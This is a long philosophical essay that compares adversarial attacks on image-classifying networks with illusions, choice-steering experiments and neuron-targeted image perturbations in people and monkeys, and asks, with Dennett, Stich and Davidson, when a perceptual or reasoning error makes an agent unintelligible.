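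Robustified networks produced more recognizable metamers, though still not fully recognizable. Among 25 such networks, however, how well a network resisted attacks was not significantly related to how well people recognized its metamers. When people couldn't recognize a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either, much as networks failed to recognize one another's pictures in Borji's experiment. Each network seems to ignore differences that people and other networks respond to.

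We judge the networks' metamers with human eyes, which can make it seem that people have nothing comparable. Buckner's birds, which have an extra color receptor, could probably distinguish many lights that look identical to us, and from their point of view our matches would be mistakes. The networks' failures are much more drastic, though, because they ignore even the difference between a dog and noise.

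Kamao and colleagues searched for human metamers directly. A participant saw a picture and an altered version of it for a fifth of a second each, then a third picture identical to one of them. The participant had to say which one it matched. A robustified network supplied the directions in which to alter the picture, and a program used the participant's answers to adjust the size of the alteration until the participant could barely tell the two versions apart.

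So researchers can run an optimized search on people without relying entirely on transfer. But this search finds changes that people don't notice, while an adversarial attack needs changes that make them give a different answer. People's inability to tell two pictures apart doesn't give an attacker a way to make them mistake a dog for a cat.

### Exaggerated signals and flashing lights

The biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen studied supernormal stimuli, exaggerated signals that animals respond to more strongly than they do to natural ones. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. Tinbergen and a colleague found that a thin red rod with white bands drew more pecks than a lifelike model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers will try to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own.

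Experimenters find such objects by varying the color, shape or size and keeping what works best, which is a slow form of optimization. But this can only strengthen a response the animal already has. For example, a better rod makes a chick peck more, but no rod will make it treat its parent as a rival. People may have similar weaknesses, such as a weakness for sweet food, but they can know about them and sometimes resist.

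Flashing images can have a much stronger effect, causing seizures in some people. In 1997, an episode of the *Pokémon* cartoon on Japanese television included red and blue flashes at a rate of 12 per second, lasting four or six seconds depending on the account. According to *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*, 685 children went to the hospital. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* reports that 76 percent of the seizure cases were first seizures, so most of these patients had no reason to look away. In a 1998 study of the incident, summarized in *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures*, Takahashi and co-authors suggested that healthy young people may have a hidden sensitivity that a dim, deep red flicker can reveal.

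Even so, only about one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy. At that rate, a program with a million viewers would reach around 250 susceptible people, which is a serious danger but far from an attack that works on most viewers. Knowing about the condition doesn't prevent the response, but it lets people avoid the trigger, for instance by covering one eye. People who don't know they have it must rely on others' precautions. Japan restricted such flashes after the broadcast, as *Stroboscopic light stimulation safety within and beyond laboratory settings* notes. International guidelines now rule out certain flashes that are faster than three per second or cover more than a quarter of the screen. According to *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children*, fewer seizures in Japan have been attributed to television since the rules came in.

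The flashes disrupt the brain, much as a power surge might crash a computer. The resulting seizure isn't a wrong answer, and nobody can use the flashes to make a viewer believe or choose a particular thing. The cartoon's makers also weren't trying to cause seizures.

### A program that learns to steer choices

The closest match to an attack on a network comes from research on choice. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used three steps. They first recorded people playing a simple game and trained a small network to predict each person's next move from the moves and rewards so far. In training, they minimized

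−(sum over all moves of log P(the move the person actually made))

which is smallest when the network gives high probabilities to the choices that people really made. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to control this imitation player. The adversary learned by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of steps, which would have taken far too long with real people. Finally, they let the adversary loose on new participants. The approach relies on transfer, as the attacks with perturbed photographs do, except that the researchers had built the stand-in from human behavior.

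In the first game, participants repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary's goal was to make them prefer a particular square. It couldn't reward that square every time, because it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. It also had to assign any rewards before each choice.

The researchers trained the imitation player on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. These participants picked the target square 70 percent of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. The imitation player picked it 76.4 percent of the time, so the attack was somewhat weaker against people.

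In simulations, the adversary rewarded the target square early on, until the player had settled on it. It then assigned rewards to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player never saw most of them. Some players tended to switch back to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it. An adversary trained against a standard learning formula instead of human data got the imitation player to choose the target only 58.1 percent of the time, which suggests that the stronger attack exploited something specific to the way people learn.

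The second game tested self-control. Participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol, which appeared on 90 percent of 350 trials, and hold back when they saw a rare one. Here the adversary controlled only the order of the symbols and couldn't react to individual responses. The researchers trained the imitation player on data from 770 people. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare symbols toward the end, when people were more likely to slip, but spaced them out enough to avoid making people alert.

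The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units and could invest any number of them with a partner. The researchers tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to return. If the participant invested 10, for example, the partner got 30, and returning 10 left both players with 20. The researchers trained the imitation player on 232 people whose partner returned random amounts. They then trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. They trained another to make the two players' total earnings equal and tested it on 155.

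Both adversaries achieved their goals. The first, which sought profit, earned significantly more than the random partner had, and the second left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either of the others. The profit-seeking adversary began with generous repayments, sometimes as much as 75 percent when the participant had invested very little, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

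All three attacks changed behavior in the intended direction, but the effects were moderate, and in the second game the adversary caused only about two extra errors in 350 trials. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that the task is so bare that any significant change is an achievement. They didn't test participants who knew about the adversary. In the first game, at least, such participants could defend themselves simply by tossing a coin, since they would then pick the target half the time on average, whatever the adversary did. The actual participants had no reason to do this, and returning to a square that has often given rewards is a sensible way to look for more.

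### Defending a choice you didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

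Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 percent, at the time. Counting everything they said in interviews afterwards raised the total to no more than 26 percent. Participants noticed somewhat more swaps when they had more time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews also showed that participants weren't just too embarrassed to mention the swap.

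Most participants went on to explain a choice they hadn't made. Some of their reasons applied only to the face they had rejected, as when someone who had picked a blond woman praised the dark hair of the woman on the card. Other reasons fitted the face they had chosen. Raters who didn't know which trials involved a swap found the explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. The researchers call the effect choice blindness.

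The card trick is a form of steering, because the experimenter decides which face the participant will end up defending. But nobody had to search for an unusual input. The trick gives people false evidence about what they chose, and they trust it, as they safely can in ordinary life. It also depends on people not expecting a swap. Johansson and colleagues note that people become suspicious once they catch one, and therefore also calculated the detection rate without the trials that followed.

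### Which cases are real analogues?

| Case | Found by optimization? | Steers people to a chosen response? | Works on most people? | Survives knowing about it? | Can people detect it and correct for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer illusion | No | Yes, in judgments of length | Yes, though its strength may vary | The appearance does | Yes, by measuring |
| Color metamers | Yes, by calculation | Yes, to a chosen color | Yes | Yes | Only with an instrument or, for objects, different lighting |
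| Supernormal stimuli | By trial and error | Only to a response the animal already has | Tinbergen's evidence is from animals | Doesn't apply to animals | Animals often don't |
| Flashing images | No | No | No | Yes, if the person keeps watching | By avoiding the trigger, if they know they are susceptible |
| Adversary trained on human choices | Yes | Yes | Shifts the average; the share of people affected is unclear | Untested | Untested, but random choices would defeat it in the first game |
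| Choice blindness | No | Yes, to defending a chosen face | Yes, most swaps go unnoticed | Probably not | Yes, once they are suspicious |

Whether a case is the same kind of thing as a targeted attack depends mostly on optimization and steering. The other three points concern how powerful it is. By this test, the adversary trained by Dezfouli and colleagues and the photographs perturbed with networks are real analogues. Color metamers also get a "yes" in both columns, but the calculation exploits people's inability to tell lights apart, and someone who calls a mixture of red and green light "yellow" has made no mistake about how it looks.

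The Müller-Lyer illusion is more reliable than any of the choice attacks, and it persists even when people know the lines' true lengths. But it can only make a line look longer or shorter, and people can correct for it with a ruler. Both sides of the argument can accept what it shows, which is that human perception can go wrong in a stable, predictable way.

No case in the table comes close to an input that an attacker can aim at any response, that works on nearly everyone, and that people can't correct for even when they know about it. Someone defending premise (4) might hope to create one by combining the strengths of these cases. Better searches might come close, since the adversary in the first game had only a small imitation player to practice on, and Kamao and colleagues mention that image generators can already produce new visual illusions. But powerful illusions and successful searches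 don't show that a search would find an input as powerful as an illusion and as flexible as an attack on a network.

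## Would an attacker with full access to a brain find stronger attacks on people?

The strongest optimized attacks on people were developed using stand-ins for them, either networks trained on photographs or programs trained to imitate players of a game, whereas the attack on the panda photograph used the target network's own parameters. A defender of premise (4), that optimized attacks would make people behave unintelligibly, can therefore say that people look robust only because nobody can inspect a brain and optimize against it. The prediction that such access would produce stronger attacks can't be tested directly, so the evidence for it comes from monkeys' neurons, brain surgery and mathematics.

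### What the attacker lacks

An attacker with white-box access to a model can use a single calculation to find the gradient, which gives the direction to nudge every pixel value. When the target is a person, the attacker sees only which button the person presses.

In the 2018 experiment with spiders and snakes, Elsayed and colleagues collected between 140 and 950 answers from each person. Each choice between two buttons gives at most one bit of information, so no participant supplied more than 950 bits, about as much as 120 typed characters. A standard test photograph has 150,528 color values. At roughly three seconds per trial, testing each value once would take more than five days without a break, and an attack usually needs dozens or hundreds of such rounds. The attacker would also learn almost nothing from each round, since a tiny change to one value hardly ever changes which button a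 person presses.

Better search methods need fewer trials. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes experiments in which a program searched for images that excite a chosen neuron in a monkey's brain. The program showed each image once, used the neuron's firing rate as a score, and proposed new images through an image generator, which leaves fewer things to vary. It did this without calculating a gradient through the brain. But a firing rate gives much more information than a button press.

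An attacker can also restore a network to its original state after every attempt, so the thousandth attempt targets the same system as the first. A person gets tired, learns, and may become suspicious, as people did when they caught the experimenter swapping photographs.

People and image classifiers also receive different input. A classifier gets one fixed grid of pixels, while people move their eyes several times a second, so a perturbation lands on a different part of the retina with each glance. People can also lean closer, touch the object or ask somebody. An attack on everything a person sees, hears and feels would compare more fairly with an attack on a classifier's entire input, but no experiment has come close to that.

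An attacker with a perfect simulation of someone's brain could compute gradients, run unlimited trials and reset the simulation so that it forgets each one. They could then show the real person a picture designed on the simulation. But neurons respond somewhat differently each time they receive the same input, so the simulation could only predict the odds of a response. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that adding this kind of randomness to networks makes them harder to attack. People might therefore remain somewhat robust even against an attacker with full access to their brains.

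### Attacks built from recordings of neurons

Researchers have made crude, partial copies of monkeys' visual systems. They record a monkey's neurons with electrodes while it looks at many pictures, then fit an artificial neural network to predict the responses. They use that network to design new images.

In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo synthesized images to control neurons in V4, an area at an intermediate stage of visual processing. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses recordings of this kind, describes data from three macaques that saw 640 gray-scale pictures of objects. The experimenters used a model based on AlexNet to predict the activity at each recording site and to synthesize patterns that should strongly excite a chosen site. In a harder version, they also tried to keep the other sites quiet. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) report in *Fooling the primate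 brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* that the synthesized images excited neurons more strongly than hundreds of natural pictures did. But the experimenters could change the images as much as they liked, and they did not explore how controlling neurons affects perception. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* describes a similar method for people, with models fitted to brain scans instead of single neurons.

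Yuan and colleagues went further and tested behavior. They fitted a network to the responses of 22 neurons in one macaque, all from areas that respond strongly to faces. They then altered photographs of human faces until the network predicted the pattern of activity that monkey faces normally produce. The fit was rough. The paper reports in one place that the network explained about 40 percent of the variation in the neurons' responses, and in another that the correlation was 0.4, which would mean it explained only 16 percent.

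They showed the altered faces to two macaques and, online, to people. The people saw each picture for at least a second and answered "human" or "monkey". The largest perturbations changed the pixels by a root-mean-square of about 28 levels out of 255, compared with about 20 for those that swayed most people in the 2023 experiment with nine categories. At that size, people called the altered human faces monkeys 64 percent of the time. When the faces were instead degraded by the same amount, for example with blur, people called them monkeys at most 14 percent of the time with any method. Attacks built jointly against 14 ordinary networks had almost no effect on people.

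This is the best evidence that more access to a brain yields stronger attacks on people. An attack based on rough knowledge of 22 neurons from another species worked far better than one based on full knowledge of 14 networks. However, the neuron-based attack also aimed at the network's internal features, while the attack on the 14 networks aimed at their labels. None of the eight methods that Yuan and colleagues tried aimed at internal features without using the neurons, so we can't tell how much the neurons contributed. The 64 percent also comes from only 20 pictures, each judged by four or five people.

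The advantage disappeared in easier tasks. Blending in a real human face was the best way to make monkey faces look human or to make meaningless noise look like a face, and it requires no knowledge of the brain. People who say a picture looks like a monkey after viewing it for a full second may be right.

The effect on the monkeys' neurons was smaller. Yuan and colleagues trained a program to tell from the recorded activity whether a monkey was looking at a human or a monkey face. It classified 19 percent of the altered human faces as monkeys.

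Yuan and colleagues estimate that fooling people took over 100 times as much image change as fooling their networks. They measured change by its mean square, which exaggerates the difference. In root-mean-square terms, people needed changes of about 27 levels to see half the human faces as monkeys, and the networks needed about 1.4, a ratio of 19. For monkey faces seen as human, the ratio was about 11. Yuan and colleagues say their estimate is probably too high anyway, because they could optimize against the networks much more easily than against people. The parity reply depends on how much of the gap this explains, which we can't determine from the experiment.

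### Sensitive neurons and stable perception

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, measured how easily small perturbations affect single recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that monkeys use to recognize objects. They defined a site's sensitivity as

sensitivity = average over pictures x of [ max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε ] / σ

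Here r is the site's response, δ is the perturbation, and σ is how much the response normally varies between pictures. A sensitivity of 1 means a perturbation can change the response by σ.

They recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's brain over six days. Each day they attacked a model of the sites, showed the monkey the results, and used its responses to improve the model for the next day. Between the second day and the sixth, as the training data grew from about 20,000 to 100,000 samples, the effect of the smallest perturbations (ε = 1) increased 2.7 times. So a better model of the same brain produced much stronger attacks on its neurons.

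Units in an ordinary network were still about ten times more sensitive than the monkey's sites, but units in two robustified networks were slightly less sensitive than those sites. Guo and colleagues had full access to the networks but only an imperfect model of the monkey, so the neurons' true sensitivity can only be higher than they measured.

A perturbation of size 1 is smaller than changing a single pixel from black to white. When 50 people had to say whether two briefly shown pictures were identical, they detected perturbations of this size with 51 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. With perturbations of about size 4 on average, pictures from a site's least preferred category, such as dogs, excited the site as strongly as pictures from its favorite category. At size 10, they excited it more strongly than pictures from the favorite category did. The strongly perturbed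 pictures usually didn't look like the favorite category at all.

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues controlled small groups of neurons in the same brain area. In six experiments with three macaques, they recorded responses to more than 10,000 photographs on one day, fitted a robustified network to about ten sites overnight, and tested perturbed photographs the next day. They tried to push the group's activity in a chosen direction without changing it in other ways. The typical push was 2.7 standard deviations, where four cover nearly the whole normal range, and was about 2.6 times as large as the unintended changes.

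They also imitated eye movements by showing eight parts of a scene in succession, for 180 milliseconds each. Their control worked about as well as it had with separate photographs, but each part needed its own perturbation. Their model predicted that no single perturbation would have the desired effect on every picture. To use this method on someone looking around freely, an attacker would have to know where the person was about to look, or track their eyes and change the image very quickly.

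A simulation in the same paper gives some idea of what full access would add. The researchers replaced the monkey with units from the network itself, so they knew the true target exactly, then fitted a model to those units as they had with the monkeys. Even with a very large set of training pictures, the ratio of intended to unintended changes was a fifth of what the fitted model predicted. So a model fitted to responses can miss much of what makes precise control possible, even when its general design is right.

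But the perturbations were almost invisible, and nobody tested whether they changed what the monkeys saw or did. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues suggest that many different states of these neurons may correspond to the same perception. If so, an attacker could change the neurons' activity a lot without making the animal mistake a dog for a cat. Guo and colleagues consider two explanations. Some later process might correct the neurons' errors, or primates' object recognition might not be robust and nobody has attacked it well enough to find out.

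### Direct stimulation of the brain

Doctors can also change brain activity without using the senses. In 2012, Parvizi and co-authors stimulated face-selective areas in a patient who had electrodes in his brain because of epilepsy, and he reported that the face of the person in front of him was changing into someone else's. In 2009, Desmurget and co-authors stimulated the parietal cortex of patients awake during brain surgery. The patients felt an urge to move a limb or speak, and with a stronger current they believed they had moved, although their muscles had not been active. Stimulating the premotor cortex made patients move without realizing it.

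These are the closest human cases to a white-box intervention, because somebody directly changes the system's state. They are not adversarial examples, which are inputs that the system processes in its usual way. An electric current bypasses or disrupts that processing. The equivalent for a network would be to overwrite its internal numbers. That can make even the most robust classifier label every picture a gibbon, but we would learn nothing about how it responds to pictures.

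The doctors also lacked the knowledge that makes white-box attacks effective. They could choose where to apply the current and how strong to make it, but they couldn't calculate its effect on each neuron. The experiments show that a human brain can get into a state in which the person sincerely reports a movement that never happened, but not that any sequence of pictures or sounds could put it there.

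### Do all classifiers have errors nearby?

Mathematics might support the parity reply without any access to brains, by showing that every classifier has weaknesses of this kind. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from pictures with random noise added to every pixel value. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy versions of a picture wrong (and μ is below one half), then

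median distance from a noisy version to the nearest error ≤ −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point with a share μ of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. For μ = 1 percent, that point is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least half the noisy versions are within about 0.23 of an error. In a small color picture with 3,072 values, the noise has a typical size of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5, more than 20 times that distance. Errors are this close because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a region that contains even 1 percent of the noisy versions can't be far from most of the others.

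The bound hardly depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Even if it misclassifies only one noisy version in a million, half of the noisy versions are within 0.48 of an error. A person could get thousands of noisy pictures right and still have errors this close.

The result holds for any classifier, but only for errors near noisy pictures. To extend it to clean pictures like the panda photograph, Ford and colleagues need the boundary between right and wrong answers to be roughly flat, as it is for a linear classifier. Nobody knows the shape of this boundary for people, but it was close to flat for most of the networks they tested. In one network that had been made more robust, the errors were farther away than they would be with a flat boundary. Another, trained to read digits, resisted small perturbations without getting any better at noisy pictures.

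Ford and colleagues also assume that noise doesn't change the correct label and that the classifier's errors form a fixed set of pictures. The second assumption doesn't fit people well, because someone who presses the wrong button on 1 percent of trials through inattention doesn't have a set of pictures they always get wrong. We could instead count a picture as an error only if the person would usually get it wrong. But there might be no such errors among lightly noisy versions of a clear photograph, and then the formula puts no limit on the distance to the nearest error. People do make consistent mistakes when the noise is very heavy, but an error close to a barely readable picture is very different from mistaking a clear photograph of a panda for a gibbon.

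Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a result that explicitly covers people. They imagine a person in a room who labels pictures on a screen, while a computer stores each label so that the same picture always gets the same one. Storing the labels also makes any mistake permanent. For pictures with 150,528 color values, their formula implies that changing at most about 630 values in each picture can change the label of more than 99 percent of the pictures in a category, provided that the category contains no more than half of all possible pictures.

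However, "all possible pictures" includes every arrangement of pixels, almost all of which look like static. Most arrangements that a person could barely recognize as a dog are probably very poor pictures of one, so it isn't surprising that a small change can make the dog unrecognizable. The theorem doesn't establish how close a good photograph of a dog is to an error. It also guarantees only that the label can change, possibly to no label at all, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label.

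Theorems about ordinary pictures depend on assumptions about those pictures. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) concludes that the limits on robustness depend on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance, and that the exact limits for real photographs can't be known. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated one relevant property from real image datasets and found that it can't fully explain why existing networks are vulnerable, so more robust classifiers may be possible.

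Human vision is often treated as proof that robust classifiers can exist. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) cites people's apparent robustness as evidence for this, and *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) also gives human vision as an example. Using this evidence against the parity reply would be circular, because the reply is that people might not stay robust if an attacker had full access to their brains.

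### Protection by feedback, or failed transfer?

Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why their pictures fooled hurried people but generally not people with plenty of time. In the networks they attacked, information flows only forward, from the picture to the label. The visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than forward ones. With more time, the brain can use this feedback to check a first impression, which may make people more robust. Or feedback may just make human vision so different from these networks that the attacks don't transfer. In that case, people with time to look could still be highly vulnerable to an attack designed for them.

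Past defenses for networks give us a reason to take the second explanation seriously. Ford and colleagues discuss several published defenses that seemed to work only because they hid useful gradients from the attacker, so the usual search couldn't find errors that were still there. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), Yue, Zhang and colleagues put a filter modeled on the retina in front of three networks, which then kept between 44 and 68 percent accuracy under a strong attack. The advantage disappeared when the researchers let the training gradient pass through the filter. A brain might likewise look robust because attackers can't access its gradients.

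Ford and colleagues suggest checking whether a defense also helps with random noise. The defenses that hid gradients didn't help. People do well on this check, since they recognize noisy pictures better than the networks of the time did. This is weak evidence that human robustness is real, because good performance in noise doesn't rule out rare errors that only an optimized search would find.

Later results suggest that both explanations are incomplete. The 2023 attacks used robustified networks, which have no feedback connections, yet they influenced people about as much at 800 milliseconds as at 100. So feedback doesn't protect people from every perturbation, and attacks built with networks that lack it can still transfer to people. But those perturbations were large enough that they may have changed what the pictures showed.

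Guo and colleagues propose attacking human behavior in repeated rounds, as they did with the monkey's neurons. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could use two models of the same person, one with feedback connections and one without. They would fit both models to answers the person gave without a time limit, attack both, and show the person the altered pictures. They would then use the new answers to improve the models for the next round. Other people, also with unlimited time, would judge the same pictures. An attack would count only if these judges still saw the original object, because otherwise the researchers might have turned it into a different one.

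If attacks built with feedback fooled the person and equally small ones built without it didn't, failed transfer would be the better explanation. If both kinds failed when the person had unlimited time, but the same procedure worked when the pictures appeared only briefly, that would be evidence that feedback protects people. It wouldn't be proof, because the stand-ins might just be better models of quick answers than of slow ones. Experiments on monkeys could help, because researchers could temporarily suppress feedback connections while the picture stays on the screen and see whether the animal starts to make the mistakes the attack was designed to cause.

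The main practical obstacle is the number of answers needed from one person. Guo and colleagues used 100,000 samples for the monkey. Collecting that many answers from a person, at about three seconds each, would take around 83 hours.

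## When does a mistake make someone unintelligible?

Better access to a brain would probably let an attacker cause more mistakes, but the parity reply needs cases in which no belief explains the person's response. Without them, it can't support premise (4), that optimized attacks would make people behave unintelligibly. Suppose a hiker glances at a large spider on the path, takes it for a snake and steps back. Anyone who knows what she thinks she saw can understand why she moved. Most attacks on human perception cause mistakes like hers.

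### False beliefs need true ones

Interpretationists, who hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behavior, have always had to allow for error. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of a man in a bar who wrongly believes that there is a snake on a barstool. He believes this because he also believes, truly, that he seems to see a snake there, that he is sitting in a bar, and that the stool is less than a yard away. The falsehood has to start somewhere, perhaps with an illusion, a failing memory or a deliberate fraud, but it grows "in a culture medium of true beliefs". A perturbed photograph can start a false belief in the same way.

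A mistake can even be evidence that someone has beliefs. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers a man rewarded for pressing the button under the longer of two pictures of pencils or cigars. If he is then shown the Müller-Lyer illusion, we expect him to press the button under the line that looks longer. We can predict this error more easily by thinking about what he believes. Some behaviorists, who tried to explain behavior without mentioning mental states, would have said that the training ties his presses to the actual lengths, which implies that the illusion shouldn't affect him.

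Dennett accepts that a creature can make mistakes and still have beliefs, but only up to a point. We are more hesitant to attribute beliefs to an animal when it is less able to adapt its behavior. We still attribute beliefs to a mouse after tricking it into a stupid one. But a newly hatched duckling follows the first moving thing it sees, and if that is a person's boot, we say only in scare quotes that the duckling "believes" the boot is its mother.

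### When the reasoning goes wrong

The man in the bar reasons well from what he seems to see. Errors of reasoning are harder for an interpretationist to explain, because in Dennett's view we can't attribute beliefs without assuming that the believer is rational. Suppose a mouse can see a cat by the hole on the left and cheese by the hole on the right. We predict that it will go right, but only because we assume it will act sensibly on what it sees. If it might have those beliefs and still do something "utterly stupid", we couldn't use them to predict where it will go.

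When a prediction about a person fails, we first suppose that he didn't hear, doesn't know English or wants something else. If those explanations keep failing, we may stop treating him as rational and predict his behavior from the design stance, using what we have learned about how he responds. Dennett's example is an asylum attendant managing a patient who obsessively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests.

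Dennett argues against loosening the standard of belief to allow a certain amount of irrationality. He compares this to adding a rule to chess under which a game with no more than k illegal moves counts as legal. Poor players who make three unnoticed illegal moves per game are still playing ordinary chess and breaking its rules. Similarly, someone who contradicts himself is failing to meet the ordinary standard of belief, not following a looser one. If we take him at his word, his beliefs are irrational, and if we insist that he is rational, he can't mean what he says. Dennett concludes that no coherent description in terms of beliefs and desires fits such a case.

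Taken strictly, this would make people unintelligible every time they reasoned badly. The parity reply would then not need adversarial attacks, because ordinary errors, such as a tired accountant's, would be enough. But premise (2), that whatever behaves unintelligibly has no beliefs, would also be absurd and would need no reply.

### The lemonade seller and the safety officer

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981, reprinted 2011), Stich argues that Dennett misdescribes how we explain people's mistakes. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, not that he believes quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. An astronaut who sets his controls wrongly may have miscalculated, or he may have forgotten to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. These everyday explanations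 refer to both beliefs and a failure of reasoning, and they are coherent.

We can't make sense of some failures, though. Stich imagines Otto, whose job is to order everyone out of a factory when a red light flashes. One day it flashes and he does nothing. We could understand this if he had been asleep, had never learned the instruction or had a sinister motive. But suppose he says that he knew the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, and that it just never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We wouldn't accept that excuse and would keep looking for a hidden belief or motive. If we found none, we would have to judge him irrational in a way we can't imagine being ourselves, and it would start to become unclear how to describe him in terms of beliefs.

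Stich explains the difference between Otto and the boy by saying that we measure other people against ourselves, not against an ideal. When we say that someone believes it is raining, we are saying that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "it is raining" and mean it. Part of that similarity is that she would draw similar conclusions. Familiar failings don't make her state less similar to ours, because we know that we share them.

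If Stich is right, whether behavior is intelligible depends partly on who is trying to understand it. We would find it hard to describe an AI system in terms of beliefs if its errors were regular but unlike ours, and the difficulty might reflect our habits of thought as much as any lack in the system. On Stich's account, a creature could even be in a belief state to which we couldn't comfortably assign a content. So the fact that no person would make a particular mistake doesn't by itself show that a system that makes it has no beliefs.

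Dennett's later position leaves more room for ordinary failings. In *True Believers*, he starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the case requires. When someone seems to be deceiving himself, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs he has, though it is still a fact that treating him as a believer works well overall. In another paper from the same period, which Stich quotes, Dennett grants that people use what they have learned about how others really think to correct their attributions, but insists that a framework of rationality underlies those attributions.

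The remaining disagreement about the lemonade seller is fairly small. Stich and Dennett can agree that the boy knows what a quarter is worth, wants to give the right change and gets the subtraction wrong. In *Making Sense of Ourselves*, a reply to Stich, Dennett questions whether we can say exactly what the boy believed as he handed over the coins. Even if we can't, we still understand nearly everything else he did.

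Premise (4) is testable only if an experiment could show that people are irrational. Some philosophers have argued that no experiment could, because any apparent irrationality would only show that the experimenters had misinterpreted the participants. Stich (1985) rejects these arguments. If he were wrong, no adversarial attack on people could support premise (4).

### Why irrationality needs a rational background

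According to Davidson's principle of charity, we should interpret people so that most of their beliefs turn out true and consistent. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he describes a friend who calls a passing ketch a "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but the smaller one stands in a different place on each. The friend may have misjudged the position of the mast. But if he has good eyes and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently than we do, and has made no mistake about the boat.

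We interpret people charitably because a belief gets its subject from its connections with other beliefs. The hiker's false belief is about a snake because she also believes that snakes are animals, that they have no legs and that some of them bite. If she believed none of this, we would have no reason to say she had mistaken anything for a snake. Davidson infers that we could not identify massive error as error, because each further false belief gives us less reason to think we know what the person's beliefs are about.

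He treats irrational action in the same way. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), a man trips on a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, he worries that the branch is sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and returns it to the path. He had a reason for each action. But if he also judged, all things considered, that going back was not worth the trouble, then going back was irrational because it went against his own better judgment. We can identify that failure only because so much else that he thinks and does makes sense.

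### Three grades of failure

Dennett, Stich and Davidson disagree about how rational a believer has to be, but their examples give us a graded test because they differ in how much of the ordinary explanation still holds after the mistake.

- False percept: the person does what would be rational if a false belief were true, like the man who moves away from the barstool.
- Failed step: an inference, a memory or a movement goes wrong, but the person's beliefs and desires still explain everything around it, as with the boy and the change.
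- Breakdown: no attribution of beliefs and desires helps, and we can predict the behavior only from how the system works.

A mistake makes someone unintelligible in terms of beliefs and desires only if it is a breakdown. Stich's Otto comes close to a breakdown, although he can still explain what his job was and what he saw.

Attributing a belief helps only if we learn something from it that we didn't put in, because we can always make up a belief to fit. Dennett jokes that his lectern could be a perfectly rational agent that believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. The prediction that it won't move is always correct, but we already knew that lecterns don't move, and we chose the belief and desire to match.

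Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter rule in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. His "unity condition" allows talk of beliefs only where it brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. The hiker's belief easily meets this condition. Because she thinks there is a snake, she may step back, shout to a friend, pick up her dog or throw a stone. These movements have little in common physically, but we can predict from the belief that any of them might occur and that all of them will stop once she sees eight legs.

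### The human cases

The volunteers who took a perturbed spider for a snake seem clearly to have had a false percept, but all they did was press one of two buttons. To warn about such experiments, Dennett imagines a mathematician strapped into a box so that he can move only his head. Asked what seven times five is and offered buttons marked "35" and "34", the mathematician will press "35" with his forehead. The connection between the sound and the head movement looks like a law only because the box allows just one sensible movement. To find out whether an animal acts on a belief, we have to let it act in some other way. If a mouse has been trained to take four steps and press a bar, and experimenters move the bar an inch farther away, we expect the mouse to take a fifth step, not to jab its nose into the air.

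A forced choice between two buttons also limits what a volunteer can express, and we can't tell from a single press whether she thought she saw a snake or her finger merely twitched. The controls in the 2018 experiment make a twitch unlikely. We can take the press as a sign of what she thought because we also know how people behave outside the laboratory, where someone who sincerely says "snake" will usually keep her hand away too.

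In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal, and anyone who trusts how they look will be wrong. The lines still look unequal after someone has measured them, but that person is not being irrational as long as they stop relying on the appearance.

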